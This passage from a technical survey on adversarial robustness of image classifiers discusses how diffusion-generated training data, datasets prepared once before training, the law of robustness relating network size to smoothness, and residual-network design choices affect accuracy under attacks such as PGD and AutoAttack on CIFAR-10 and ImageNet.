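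In this analysis, pseudo-labelled data adds nothing when there is no attacker, because a linear model trained on labels from an earlier linear model reproduces that model, mistakes included. As the attacker's perturbation budget grows, the error of plain adversarial training grows much faster than the error introduced by the pseudo-labels, and generated data starts to help.

The reason is that a robust model needs to know more. In their linear regression example, the best ordinary weights θ₀ depend only on how the output varies with the inputs. The best robust weights are

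θ_ε = (I + λΣ⁻¹)⁻¹ θ₀,

where Σ is the covariance of the inputs and λ is a number set by the attacker's budget. If the inputs are uncorrelated, this multiplies each weight by v/(v + λ), where v is the variance of that input. With λ = 1, an input with variance 4 keeps 80% of its weight, and one with variance 0.25 keeps 20%. The learner has to estimate these variances, and it can do so without labels.

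That explains why unlabelled real images help. A generator fitted to the same data helps if it is built on a correct assumption. For example, if inputs far apart in the list are almost uncorrelated, a generator with this assumption built in can estimate the covariance matrix Σ more accurately from the same sample. The classifier then benefits from the better estimate by training on the generated images. Plain adversarial training has no obvious way to use the assumption directly.

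Diffusion models plausibly do something similar for photographs, since their design suits images and their training task differs from classification. This fits the measurements, but the proof covers only linear and logistic models. Xing later extended the analysis to two-layer neural networks in *Adversarial Training in High-Dimensional Regression*, but these are still far simpler than a WideResNet.

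### Coverage, memorising and easy images

Gowal and colleagues tried to identify what makes a generator useful. They took 10,000 images from a generator, 10,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and used features from a standard network to find each generated image's nearest neighbour in the combined set. For an ideal generator, a third of the neighbours would come from each group. If a generator copied its training images, all the neighbours would be training images, but its FID would still be nearly perfect.

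| Generator | Neighbour in training set | Neighbour in test set | Neighbour among generated images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 29.29% | 29.17% | 41.54% | 60.73% |
| StyleGAN2 | 28.13% | 27.22% | 44.65% | 58.17% |
| BigGAN | 14.97% | 14.81% | 70.22% | 55.99% |
| VDVAE | 11.97% | 12.14% | 75.89% | 55.51% |
| Gaussian fit | 0.13% | 0.22% | 99.65% | 55.37% |

The generators rank in the same order in every column. DDPM images lie as close to unseen test images as to training images, so DDPM has memorised little and produces images that fall between its training examples. MixUp images have a training image as their nearest neighbour 90% of the time, which may be why MixUp adds so little robustness. This evidence is only suggestive, as Gowal and colleagues admit, because it covers five generators and uses a rough measure of distance, but it agrees with Sehwag and colleagues'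 ranking.

A second explanation for why generated images help is that the classifier memorises less. Figures from Wang and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much this contributes. Adding a million generated images raised accuracy at the end of training by about 18 points, and early stopping alone recovers nine of those. That leaves nine points to explain, though less memorising may account for some of them too, because a network stopped early may already have memorised something.

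Training on many generated images does not by itself prevent overfitting. Gowal and colleagues trained one network only on BigGAN images and another only on DDPM images. The BigGAN network overfitted to the narrow range of images BigGAN produces, scoring 43.34% on real test images and 51.61 points higher on new BigGAN images. The DDPM network scored 58.43% on real test images and 5.74 points higher on new DDPM images.

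The same result counts against a third idea, that generated images help because they are easier to classify. BigGAN's images were the easiest but helped much less than DDPM's. Researchers also disagree on whether good generated images are easier to classify than the originals. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* cites a finding that diffusion images are easier. Wang and colleagues infer the reverse, because accuracy on the training data fell as they added generated images. Accuracy would also fall if the network memorised less, so this does not show that the generated images are harder.

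### Learning from the diffusion model's internal features

Huang and colleagues also suspect that image quality may not be the main reason for the gains. They also use the diffusion model as a source of features. To remove noise from a picture, the model has to represent what the picture shows, and its intermediate layers hold that representation.

A simple linear classifier on top of these features resists small attacks better than an ordinary network does, but it falls well short of adversarial training at larger budgets. The features are also more varied than those of an adversarially trained network. Huang and colleagues therefore add them to adversarial training as a guide, a method they call diffusion representation alignment:

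1. Add a little noise to the clean training image, pass it through a frozen diffusion model, and record the features from a middle layer.
2. Pass the attacked version of the image through the classifier and record its features.
3. Convert the classifier's features to the diffusion model's format with a small extra network, which trains along with the classifier.
4. Subtract 1.2 times the cosine similarity of the two sets of features from the usual adversarial loss.

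The classifier thus learns to extract from an attacked image the features that the diffusion model extracts from the clean one. The diffusion model and the extra network are needed only during training, so classifying an image takes no more computation than before.

| Dataset and network | Generated images | AutoAttack accuracy without alignment | With alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | None | 55.27% | 57.71% |
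| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 63.35% | 64.09% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 67.31% | 67.86% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 71.31% | 72.03% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | None | 49.40% | 51.77% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 54.34% | 56.42% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 4 million | 54.88% | 55.53% |

Both datasets use their usual ℓ∞ budgets. Clean accuracy rose in every row, with the largest gain, 4.6 points, in the first. On CIFAR-10, robustness improves much less when the network also trains on generated images, so the two uses of the diffusion model seem to overlap. On ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B gains about two points either way.

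A control experiment shows that the denoising task itself matters. Huang and colleagues trained a network of the same design to classify noisy images and used its features as the guide. Robust accuracy fell from 64.09% to 62.62%, lower than with no guide.

They also tested a fourth explanation for the benefit of generated images, that these lead the classifier to concentrate its information in fewer directions. They counted how many of the most important directions in its features the classifier needed to retain 99% of its clean accuracy. It needed 14 with plain adversarial training and 11 with generated images added. Alignment also improves robustness, but it raised the number to 42 without generated images and 15 with them. Compact features may be a side effect of generated data, and are clearly not required for robustness.

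### Where generated images help little

Results with the same type of generator can conflict. Sehwag and colleagues found that StyleGAN images lowered a WRN-34-10 from 53.1% to 52.5%, while Gowal and colleagues gained 3.73 points from StyleGAN2. Gowal and colleagues tuned the share of real images for each generator, and the best share varied, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Xing and colleagues' theory predicts that a small number of images from a poor generator can help, but that the errors in a large number outweigh the benefit unless the loss gives those images less weight. They tested an automatic way to set the weight on a small task, telling aeroplanes from cars with 1,000 labelled pictures. With 2,000 extra pictures, half of which showed neither aeroplanes nor cars, adjusting the weight raised robust accuracy from 76.1% to 79.4%.

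Early attempts on ImageNet gained little. Sehwag and colleagues added 0.3 points at 64 by 64 resolution. At full size, Gowal and colleagues' 5 million DDPM images improved a ResNet-152 by 2.27 points after 100 epochs but by only 0.86 after 200, and a smaller ResNet-50 gained almost nothing. In Huang and colleagues' table the gain is larger, about five points for ConvNeXt-B. But they used a newer generator, and their networks had already trained on a large outside image collection, so the result is weak evidence about training on ImageNet alone.

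*Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that generators also produce too many typical images of each class and too few unusual ones. Choosing images for variety as well as realism let an ordinary classifier reach 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 300,000 generated images, compared with about 500,000 when images were chosen at random. Filters that keep the images most typical of their label made the imbalance worse. Wang and colleagues' filter, which keeps the images a classifier scores highest, may have the same drawback, but Liu and colleagues did not test adversarial training.

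Selecting among generated images has so far brought modest gains in adversarial training. Sehwag and colleagues picked the images that were hardest to tell from real ones and gained about half a point over a random choice under ℓ∞. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Contrastive Guided Diffusion Process* (2022) instead steers the diffusion model while it generates, using a loss that compares images with one another, to try to get more robustness from each image. Such methods are needed because the best CIFAR-10 results above used 50 million generated images, a thousand for every real one.

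## Changing the dataset once instead of attacking during training

Adding generated images makes networks more robust, but training still requires a fresh attack at every step. A stricter data-centric approach alters the dataset once, before training, and then trains in the ordinary way. If this worked, one group could prepare a dataset and anyone else could train a robust network on it with little more computation than an ordinary network needs. The survey *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) calls this a defence on raw data and classes adversarial training as a defence during training.

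### A dataset of robust features

The approach grew out of an explanation for adversarial examples in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). The paper argues that ordinary networks are easy to fool because they rely on patterns that do predict the label but that a small change to the input can reverse.

Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, and a feature f(x) is any number computed from the image. The feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image. If the average is 0.1 and the attacker can lower it by 0.2, the feature is useful but not robust. Ordinary training uses useful features whether or not they are robust, because both kinds lower the loss.

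To show that fragile features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled it as that class. Nearly all the new labels look wrong to a person. A network trained on these images still classified 63.3% of the normal test images correctly.

They also built a dataset meant to contain only robust features. They trained a network adversarially and recorded the output of its last internal layer, g(x), for each training image x. Then they took an unrelated training image, adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps until its g matched that of x, and gave the result the label of x. Any feature that the robust network ignores comes mostly from the unrelated image, so it should not help predict the label.

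Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on this dataset in the ordinary way and tested them with PGD on normal CIFAR-10 test images, under ℓ2:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at ε = 0.25 | Accuracy at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on CIFAR-10 | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, on the robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, on a robust dataset started from noise | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
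| Ordinary, on a dataset made with a non-robust network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on CIFAR-10 | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

The fourth row is a control showing that the robustness comes from the robust network's features, not from the rebuilding procedure. But much of the robustness is lost in the process, and obtaining g requires adversarial training first.

### Hidden gradients caused by data

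Even the partial robustness in the table is in doubt. *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?* (Tsilivis, Su and Kempe, 2022) reports results for four convolutional networks trained on the published robust dataset. At an ℓ2 budget of about 0.5, their accuracy was 27% to 64% under PGD but 0.2% to 7% under AutoAttack.

This defence failed for a reason similar to that of defensive distillation. The networks became extremely confident on almost every test image, so the cross-entropy gradient vanished. On a version of the dataset made for ℓ∞ attacks, one small network kept 52.18% accuracy at 8/255 under APGD-CE, which uses that gradient, but only 0.03% under Square Attack, which uses no gradient. Earlier cases of hidden gradients had come from unusual model components, such as rounding or randomness, but these networks were standard and only the training data had changed.

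Other tests of the same dataset gave better results. Ilyas and colleagues had also tried an attack that avoids the vanishing gradient by comparing output scores directly. It lowered accuracy at ε = 0.25 by no more than two points. *Towards Robust Dataset Learning* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports 14.56% accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, where none of Tsilivis and colleagues' four networks exceeded 5%.

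Different training methods may explain the gap. Wu and colleagues briefly fine-tuned a network that had already learned CIFAR-10. Tsilivis and colleagues trained from scratch, mostly for up to 2,000 epochs, and kept the settings that did best under PGD, a choice that could favour networks with vanishing gradients. The dataset probably gives some real robustness, but much less than adversarial training does.

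### Optimising the images directly

Wu and colleagues treat the training images themselves as the thing to be learned. Their method starts from the original dataset and repeats three steps:

1. Update a network with one ordinary training step on the current version of the dataset.
2. Attack the original images with PGD, using that network.
3. Adjust the images in the dataset so that training on them would lower the network's loss on the attacked images.

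The justification for the method is a simplified model in which one input value equals the label, say, 97% of the time, and many others are each only weakly related to it. An ordinary linear classifier relies mostly on the weak values, and can be over 99% accurate on clean inputs but under 0.2% accurate under attack. The best dataset replaces every weak value with a constant, so the classifier can learn only from the strong one. It is then 97% accurate with or without an attack, as long as the attack's budget is below 1.

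In the simplified model, a fixed dataset is enough because we know which values to erase. Photographs don't come with such a list, and the gains there are smaller. These are Wu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results after ordinary training on 50,000 images of each kind:

| Training images | AutoAttack accuracy at 2/255 | AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 6.28% | 0.02% |
| Adversarial examples for a robust network | 10.51% | 0.21% |
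| Ilyas and colleagues' robust dataset | 36.36% | 14.56% |
| Adversarial examples for an ordinary network | 48.21% | 17.86% |
| Wu and colleagues' learned dataset | 54.74% | 26.79% |

Preparing the learned dataset took about two hours on one graphics card, and fine-tuning a network on it took at most ten minutes. Wu and colleagues say adversarial training takes more than a day on the same card. However, they give no result at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, and accuracy had already halved when the budget rose from 2/255 to 4/255.

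Tsilivis and colleagues also optimised the images, using a formula that predicts what a very wide network would learn from a given dataset. A small convolutional network trained on the optimised images scored 67.03% under PGD at 8/255, compared with 31.49% for the same network after adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, the network scored 0.00% when trained on the optimised images and 26.18% after adversarial training.

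### Why stored adversarial examples lose their force

The simplest way to prepare a dataset is to run the attack once and save the adversarial examples. However, each example targets the network as it was at the time of the attack.

A classifier trained on stored adversarial examples can still be fooled by new ones, as the three-value classifier used earlier shows. With weights (2, −1, 0.5), the worst change to the input (0.3, 0.2, 0.4) at ε = 0.2 gives (0.1, 0.4, 0.2), which scores −0.1 and is misclassified. Suppose that training on this stored example changes the weights to (1, 2, −1). The stored example now scores 0.7 and the clean input 0.3, so both are classified correctly. But a new attack on these weights gives (0.1, 0, 0.6), which scores −0.5 and is misclassified. Adversarial training would have found this attack at the next step.

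In this example, the stored adversarial input is easier to classify than the clean one. Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained network showed the same warning sign.

Wu and colleagues' table also shows, surprisingly, that adversarial examples for a robust network are nearly useless as training data, while those for an ordinary network help. Ilyas and colleagues' theory suggests a reason. An attack on an ordinary network reverses fragile features, so a new network trained on the results learns not to rely on them. Changing those features does little to fool a robust network, so an attack on one is likely to leave them alone, and a new network trained on the results can still rely on them.

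### The 2022 competition

In 2022, Alibaba and Tsinghua University ran a competition in data-centric robust learning as part of a workshop at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. Entrants submitted up to 50,000 labelled images, which the organisers used to train networks that entrants could not change. But entrants did choose the optimiser, learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs.

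The first stage used a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121. The top 50 entrants went on to a second stage with two different networks and a new test set. In that stage they could adjust the training settings but not their images. The private test sets mixed clean images, adversarial examples and images with common corruptions such as snow or noise. According to Zhong and colleagues, the organisers averaged accuracy over the three kinds of image and then over the networks. If two entries tied, the one with the smaller dataset won.

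Zhong and colleagues came third of 3,691 in the first stage, with 98.96 points against 75.23 for the original dataset. They came fourth in the second stage, with 85.19 against 63.31. Their dataset contained no clean images. A fifth of the images were adversarial examples, and each of the rest had one of 14 corruptions. They computed the adversarial examples against five networks at once, with random transformations and smoothed gradients, so that the examples would also fool other networks.

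In their own tests on six networks, this raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on the adversarial images from 32.73% to 60.52%, but a MobileNetV2's only from 43.25% to 46.99%. They concede that the gains are smaller than those of the best model-centric methods.

These scores probably overstate accuracy on unseen images. Zhong and colleagues drew their 50,000 images from all 60,000 in CIFAR-10, including the official test images, which the organisers had advised against using. According to *Towards Efficient Data-Centric Robust Machine Learning with Noise-based Augmentation*, which describes the eighth-place entry, the competition's test images came from that same test set.

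The eighth-placed team combined PGD examples with two kinds of random noise. They also tested each ingredient alone on the second-stage networks:

| Training images | Accuracy on adversarial images | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 37–38% | 66.4% |
| PGD examples, 8/255 | 79–81% | 70.6% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 53–54% | 74.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 64–65% | 76.1% |

Networks trained in the ordinary way already scored 37–38% on the adversarial images, although they score essentially 0% against an attacker who knows the network. The organisers had computed those images in advance on other networks, so none of the attacks targeted a network trained on an entry's data. The competition therefore measured resistance to a fixed mixture of altered images, a much easier task than the one on RobustBench.

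### Data-centric Robust Learning

Yang and colleagues chose this easier task deliberately. Their method, Data-centric Robust Learning (DRL), aims to stop transferred attacks by someone who does not know the target network, its prepared dataset or its loss function. It works as follows:

1. Train ordinary networks of the same design as the target.
2. Use PGD on them to make 100,000 adversarial examples, and add these to the 50,000 clean images.
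3. Start from an ordinarily trained network and train it for another 30 epochs with the usual loss.
4. In each epoch, use only the 50,000 images on which the network is least confident of the right answer.

Yang and colleagues compared DRL with adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They computed all the attacks on other networks, at 8/255. These are the results for a WRN-28-10:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Transferred PGD | Transferred attack from several networks | Training images generated |
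|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.85% | 49.46% | 10.18% | – |
| PGD training | 84.66% | 84.11% | 82.69% | 5 million |
| TRADES | 83.99% | 83.02% | 81.98% | 5 million |
| DRL | 83.83% | 88.60% | 87.06% | 150,000 |

DRL beats both forms of adversarial training on transferred attacks with about a thirty-third of the images. That count excludes the ordinary training DRL needs beforehand, so the true reduction is smaller. On a ResNet-18, DRL also had higher clean accuracy than PGD training (86.46% compared with 78.88%).

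An extended version adds 50,000 diffusion images, more types of attack and ordinary image corruptions. It reached 95.92% against the strongest transferred attack, while Wang and colleagues' adversarially trained network reached 90.74%.

But DRL classifies attacked images more accurately than clean ones, which is the warning sign described above. It has learned to recognise a type of attack, and its accuracy falls as the attacker learns more. An attacker who knew the prepared dataset and the loss function could train a better substitute network, and attacks made with that network cut accuracy to 34.69% on the WRN-28-10 and 42.51% on the ResNet-18.

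Yang and colleagues report no white-box tests, in which the attacker has the target network. In their tests, Square Attack cut accuracy to 1.91% on the WRN-28-10 and 4.22% on the ResNet-18 with 2,500 queries per image. A white-box attacker could run the same attack, so white-box robust accuracy cannot be higher than these figures. By the usual standard, DRL is therefore barely more robust than ordinary training.

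Yang and colleagues suggest adding a second defence that adjusts the output scores to mislead attackers who rely on queries. This raised accuracy under Square Attack to about 77–79%. The adjustment does not help against an attacker who has the network and can bypass it.

### When a fixed dataset is enough

A dataset prepared in advance can work well if the attack is also fixed in advance. A 2025 particle physics competition tested classifiers on a mix of clean data and data altered by one known method, the Random Distribution Shuffle Attack. The winners, Stefanopoulos and Voskou, generated 15 million training samples with a procedure derived from that attack and trained a network on them (*Colliding with Adversaries at ECML-PKDD 2025 Model Robustness Competition 1st Prize Solution*, 2025). It scored 80% on the mixed data, two points ahead of the runner-up. They also designed a new network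 for the task, so the result does not show how much the data contributed.

Recent work on defending against attackers who can adapt has mostly turned to dataset distillation, which compresses a training set into a much smaller synthetic one and is unrelated to defensive distillation. *Robust Dataset Distillation by Matching Adversarial Trajectories* (2025) describes a method that records how a network's weights change during adversarial training, smooths that path by averaging, and designs synthetic images so that ordinary training on them follows a similar path. Networks trained on these images became more robust without adversarial training, although, as with Ilyas and colleagues' dataset, someone still has to do adversarial training once to create the images.

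Another method, GUARD, avoids that step by penalising curvature in the loss while it creates the images, which lowers an upper bound on the loss under attack. *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation* (2025), a survey, describes GUARD but calls adversarial robustness relatively underexplored in this area. It also cites a benchmark in which adding more distilled images did not always make networks more robust. Research on how robust distilled datasets are continued in *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (2026).

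## Network designs that gain more from adversarial training

Preparing the data once has not replaced adversarial training, so most people who work on the model keep the training loop and change the network. Many designs were left to try, because for years nearly all work on adversarial training used WideResNets, a design from 2016, and varied the loss or the data.

### Why small networks fail

Mądry and colleagues used MNIST digits to test the effect of network size. They began with a convolutional network that had two filters in the first layer, four in the second and then a fully connected layer of 64 units, and they kept doubling its size. They trained each size on clean images, on FGSM examples and on PGD examples at ε = 0.3.

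The small networks could learn the digits by ordinary training, but under PGD training they gave every image the same answer, which is right about a tenth of the time. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, estimated from Mądry and colleagues' graph that robust accuracy jumped from roughly 10% to roughly 90% at about 200,000 weights and reached about 95% at 3 million.

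One reason may be that a small network cannot represent the decision boundary needed for robust accuracy. Ordinary accuracy only requires the boundary to pass between the training images, while robust accuracy also requires it to avoid the box of permitted changes around each image. A straight line that separates two groups of points may cut through many of their boxes, and a boundary that avoids them all can be far more complicated.

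Size helped on CIFAR-10 too, where Mądry and colleagues compared a ResNet with a version ten times as wide. Larger networks reached a lower loss on attacked training images and were harder to fool with attacks computed on another network.

### A law relating size to smoothness

Bubeck and Sellke proved a general result of this kind. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the fastest rate at which a function's output can change as its input moves. Suppose a function outputs +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the prediction flips at 0. To flip the prediction for an input that scores +1, an attacker must move the input an ℓ2 distance of at least 1/L, so a small L guarantees some robustness.

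Let p be the number of weights, n the number of training examples and d the number of values in each input. If a function fits the training data so closely that it has memorised some of the noise in the labels, then, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,

L ≥ √(nd/p).

Fitting n numbers takes about n adjustable weights. With p = n, the bound is √d, or about 55 for CIFAR-10 images, so the function must be steep somewhere. Lowering the bound to 1 takes p = nd, or 3,072 weights per training image, which is about 154 million in all. A WRN-28-10 has 36.5 million weights and a WRN-70-16 has 267 million.

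The proof is short in outline. Take random labels of +1 and −1:

1. Choose one function with Lipschitz constant L before looking at the data.
2. In high dimensions, a function that varies slowly is nearly constant over most of the data. Either the inputs where it equals +1 or those where it equals −1 must therefore be rare, with a probability of at most about e^(−d/L²).
3. To fit the labels, the function has to hit the rare set for a good share of the n examples. The chance of that is at most about e^(−nd/L²).
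4. A network with p weights can represent about e^p noticeably different functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about e^(p − nd/L²).
5. If p is much smaller than nd/L², that chance is almost zero. A function that does fit must have L of at least about √(nd/p).

For some kinds of data the bound is nearly the best possible. Random points on a sphere lie far apart, so a function can fit them with a smooth bump at each one. This function takes n(d + 1) numbers and keeps L constant, but it is useless on new inputs because it falls to zero between the bumps. The law concerns how smoothly a network can fit its training set, so having enough weights does not guarantee robust accuracy on test images.

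### What the law assumes

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which is the property used in step 2. Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere have it, and so do many small variations on these. The theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions.
- The labels contain some noise. Without it, a small family of functions might happen to include a smooth one that fits perfectly.
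- The weights are not astronomically large, and the output changes smoothly as they change.
- L measures changes in ℓ2 distance, while most benchmarks use ℓ∞. Bubeck and Sellke believe that a similar law holds for ℓ∞ but did not prove it.

The theorem also applies to functions with numerical outputs rather than to classifiers as such. A classifier's Lipschitz constant L is not very informative, because rescaling the scores changes L but not the decisions. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) replace L with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. They prove that a classifier with about n weights that fits noisy data must have a small average distance, and that a large average distance requires about nd weights. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the average distance grew with network width.

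Their proof still assumes isoperimetry, which nobody has established for photographs. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops that assumption and concludes that fitting data robustly does not always require so many weights.

Bubeck and Sellke applied the law to real data in a discussion they call highly speculative. They replaced the number of pixels with an effective dimension, since real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count allows. For MNIST, an effective dimension between 15 and 150 gives 1 to 10 million weights, somewhat more than the 200,000 to 3 million in Mądry and colleagues' experiment. For ImageNet, their estimate is 10 to 100 billion weights, about a hundred times the size of the robust networks of the time. They based that estimate on 14 million images. The 1,000-class version that robustness researchers use has roughly a tenth as many, which would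 lower the estimate about tenfold.

Bubeck and Sellke's law does not apply to a network whose training stops before it fits the noise, and they cite Rice and colleagues' early stopping as evidence that this works in practice. Compressing a large robust network into a small one does not avoid the law, because the same bound applies to the small network with only a logarithmic correction.

### More than 1,200 residual networks

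The law includes the number of weights in a network but not how they are arranged. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) adversarially trained more than 1,200 networks, mostly with TRADES for 100 epochs, and found in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* that the arrangement matters a good deal. (They are not the Huang and colleagues who used a diffusion model's internal features.)

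All of these were residual networks, the family that includes WideResNets. A residual network is a chain of blocks, each of which adds the result of its convolutions to its input. On CIFAR-10 the blocks form three stages, and the second and third stages each begin by halving the image resolution. Depth is the number of blocks, and width is the number of channels, or feature maps, in each block.

Several changes to the block made networks more robust:

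- **Pre-activation** applies the activation function before each convolution instead of after it. This helped the basic two-convolution block of a WideResNet substantially and other blocks slightly.
- **Bottleneck blocks** use three convolutions (1×1, 3×3 and 1×1) in place of two 3×3 ones. They did better than basic blocks in large networks and worse in small ones.
- **Aggregated convolutions** split a convolution into several parallel ones. **Hierarchical convolutions** also split it, but arrange the parts in a sequence so that later parts build on earlier ones.
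- **Residual squeeze-and-excitation** is a modified version of a standard module that reweights channels.

The standard squeeze-and-excitation module averages each channel over the whole image, feeds the averages through a small network to get a weight between 0 and 1 for each channel, and multiplies each channel by its weight. The module usually improves clean accuracy in ordinary training, but in Huang and colleagues' adversarial training it lowered robust accuracy from 57.49% to 56.87%, possibly because it suppressed some channels too strongly.

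The remedy was to add the module's input back to its output. Suppose two channels get weights of 0.1 and 0.9. The standard module multiplies the second channel's strength relative to the first by 9. Adding the input raises the weights to 1.1 and 1.9, so the relative strength is multiplied by only about 1.7, and no channel can be scaled to zero. With this change, robust accuracy rose to 57.86%.

Huang and colleagues then added the changes one at a time to a network the size of a WRN-70-16. Every row uses pre-activation, and the attack is twenty-step PGD at 8/255:

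| Block | Weights | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | PGD accuracy, CIFAR-10 | PGD accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 267 million | 85.51% | 56.78% | 29.76% |
| Bottleneck | 265 million | 85.47% | 57.49% | 32.08% |
| + aggregated convolutions | 265 million | 85.47% | 57.50% | 31.63% |
| + hierarchical convolutions | 262 million | 86.29% | 59.48% | 33.46% |
| + residual squeeze-and-excitation | 270 million | 86.55% | 60.48% | 33.88% |

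The design gains 3.7 points on CIFAR-10 with almost no change in size, and it also raises clean accuracy. More than half of the 3.7-point gain comes from the hierarchical convolutions. The aggregated convolutions have no measurable effect under PGD on CIFAR-10 and slightly lower the CIFAR-100 figure.

### Deep and narrow networks

To study the effect of network shape, Huang and colleagues trained 343 networks with different numbers of blocks in the three stages and 512 with different widths. Adding blocks or channels did not reliably improve robustness. Their placement mattered more, and the best networks had a small third stage.

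They then varied depth against width while holding computation fixed. Robust accuracy rose as networks became deeper and narrower, peaked at a depth-to-width ratio of 7:3, and fell quickly beyond that. The ratio compares the total number of blocks with the sum of the three stages' widening factors, which measure width as a multiple of an early narrow ResNet's. A WRN-28-10 has 12 blocks and a total widening factor of 30, so depth makes up 29% of the sum, compared with 41% for a WRN-70-16. The best ratio would be a different number if width were measured in other units, so 7:3 is a guideline specific to this family of networks.

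Huang and colleagues call networks with both the new block and the new shape RobustResNets. After 100 epochs of TRADES, the largest, with 147 million weights, reached 56.29% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 52.80% for a WRN-70-16. The smallest, RobustResNet-A1, has 19.2 million weights and reached 54.42%, also beating the WRN-70-16, which is 14 times its size. This shows that counting weights is a poor way to choose between designs. The result is consistent with Bubeck and Sellke's law, which limits what small networks can do but does not predict which of two networks will do better.

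The gain gets smaller as the training improves. RobustResNet-A1 needs about as much computation as a WRN-28-10, and these are their AutoAttack accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Training | WRN-28-10 | RobustResNet-A1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, 100 epochs | 51.66% | 54.42% | 2.8 points |
| 400 epochs with weight averaging and CutMix | 57.50% | 59.39% | 1.9 points |
| Weight averaging and 500,000 extra real images | 62.80% | 63.70% | 0.9 points |

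Other groups trained the WideResNets in the last two rows, so some of the difference may come from details of training.

### Robust Principles

Huang and colleagues worked with small images. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, did most of their exploration on ImageNet, where they started from a ResNet-50 and used a fast training method. They made four changes one after another and tested each network with ten-step PGD at 4/255:

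| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.05% | 30.59% |
| + new depths and widths | 57.85% | 33.87% |
| + new stem | 58.00% | 34.90% |
| + squeeze-and-excitation | 60.22% | 36.43% |
| + SiLU activation | 62.02% | 39.65% |

The number of weights only grew from 25.7 to 26.2 million.

Peng and colleagues measure a network's width relative to its depth by dividing the number of channels in each stage by the number of blocks and averaging over all stages but the last. The best networks had a value between 7.5 and 13.5. An ordinary ResNet-50 has a value of 32, so it is too wide and too shallow. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding, and the rule also works for networks with more than three stages.

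The stem is the first part of the network, which shrinks the image before the main blocks. A convolutional stem slides overlapping filters across the image. A patch stem, which became popular with transformers, cuts the image into separate squares. Peng and colleagues started with 4×4 patches four pixels apart and moved them closer together to increase the overlap. PGD accuracy rose from 31.68% without overlap to 32.41%, 32.83% and finally 33.20% with patches one pixel apart. A convolutional stem that shrinks the image more gradually reached 33.08%. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) also used a convolutional stem in a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network that normally uses patches.

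With full adversarial training on ImageNet, the modified ResNet-50 reached 44.14% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 34.96% for the original. It also beat an unmodified WRN-101-2, which has 127 million weights and reached 42.00%.

On CIFAR-10 the gains were smaller and less consistent. Modifying a WRN-28-10 added only 0.31 points with TRADES. With a million generated images it added 3.45 points, from 61.66% to 65.11%, but that baseline looks low. Wang and colleagues had reported 63.35% for the same network, number of generated images and training length, which would make the gain 1.76 points. A modified WRN-70-16 trained on 50 million generated images reached 71.07%, just 0.38 points above the ordinary version.

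That small gain did not extend to a different kind of attack. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* took both WRN-70-16 networks, which had been trained against ℓ∞ attacks, and tested them under ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 0.5. The modified network scored 68.71% and the ordinary one 69.78%.

### Where the two studies disagree

Peng and colleagues used the standard squeeze-and-excitation module, which Huang and colleagues had found harmful. They suggest that the reduction ratio r explains the difference. This setting controls how far the module's small inner network compresses the channel information, so a module with 64 channels and r = 16 has only four inner units. Huang and colleagues had tested the standard module only at r = 16. Peng and colleagues tried six values on CIFAR-10 with a WRN-22-10, which scored 48.38% under AutoAttack without the module:

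| Reduction ratio | AutoAttack accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49.14% | +0.76 |
| 4 | 49.13% | +0.75 |
| 8 | 49.11% | +0.73 |
| 16 | 48.89% | +0.51 |
| 32 | 48.20% | −0.18 |
| 64 | 47.44% | −0.94 |

Less compression is better, but the module still helps at r = 16, where Huang and colleagues found that it hurts, so the ratio alone cannot explain the disagreement. The module's position does not seem to explain it either. Huang and colleagues also tried attaching the module to the 3×3 convolution, as Peng and colleagues did on ImageNet, and accuracy under PGD fell by 0.39 points.

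Huang and colleagues also used TRADES and a network with about ten times as many weights, built from bottleneck blocks, while Peng and colleagues used plain PGD training for this test. Either the loss or the network could determine whether the module helps. The effects on CIFAR-10 are also small, under one point in either direction for any reasonable setting. On ImageNet, Peng and colleagues gained about two points by adding the module to an otherwise unchanged ResNet-50.

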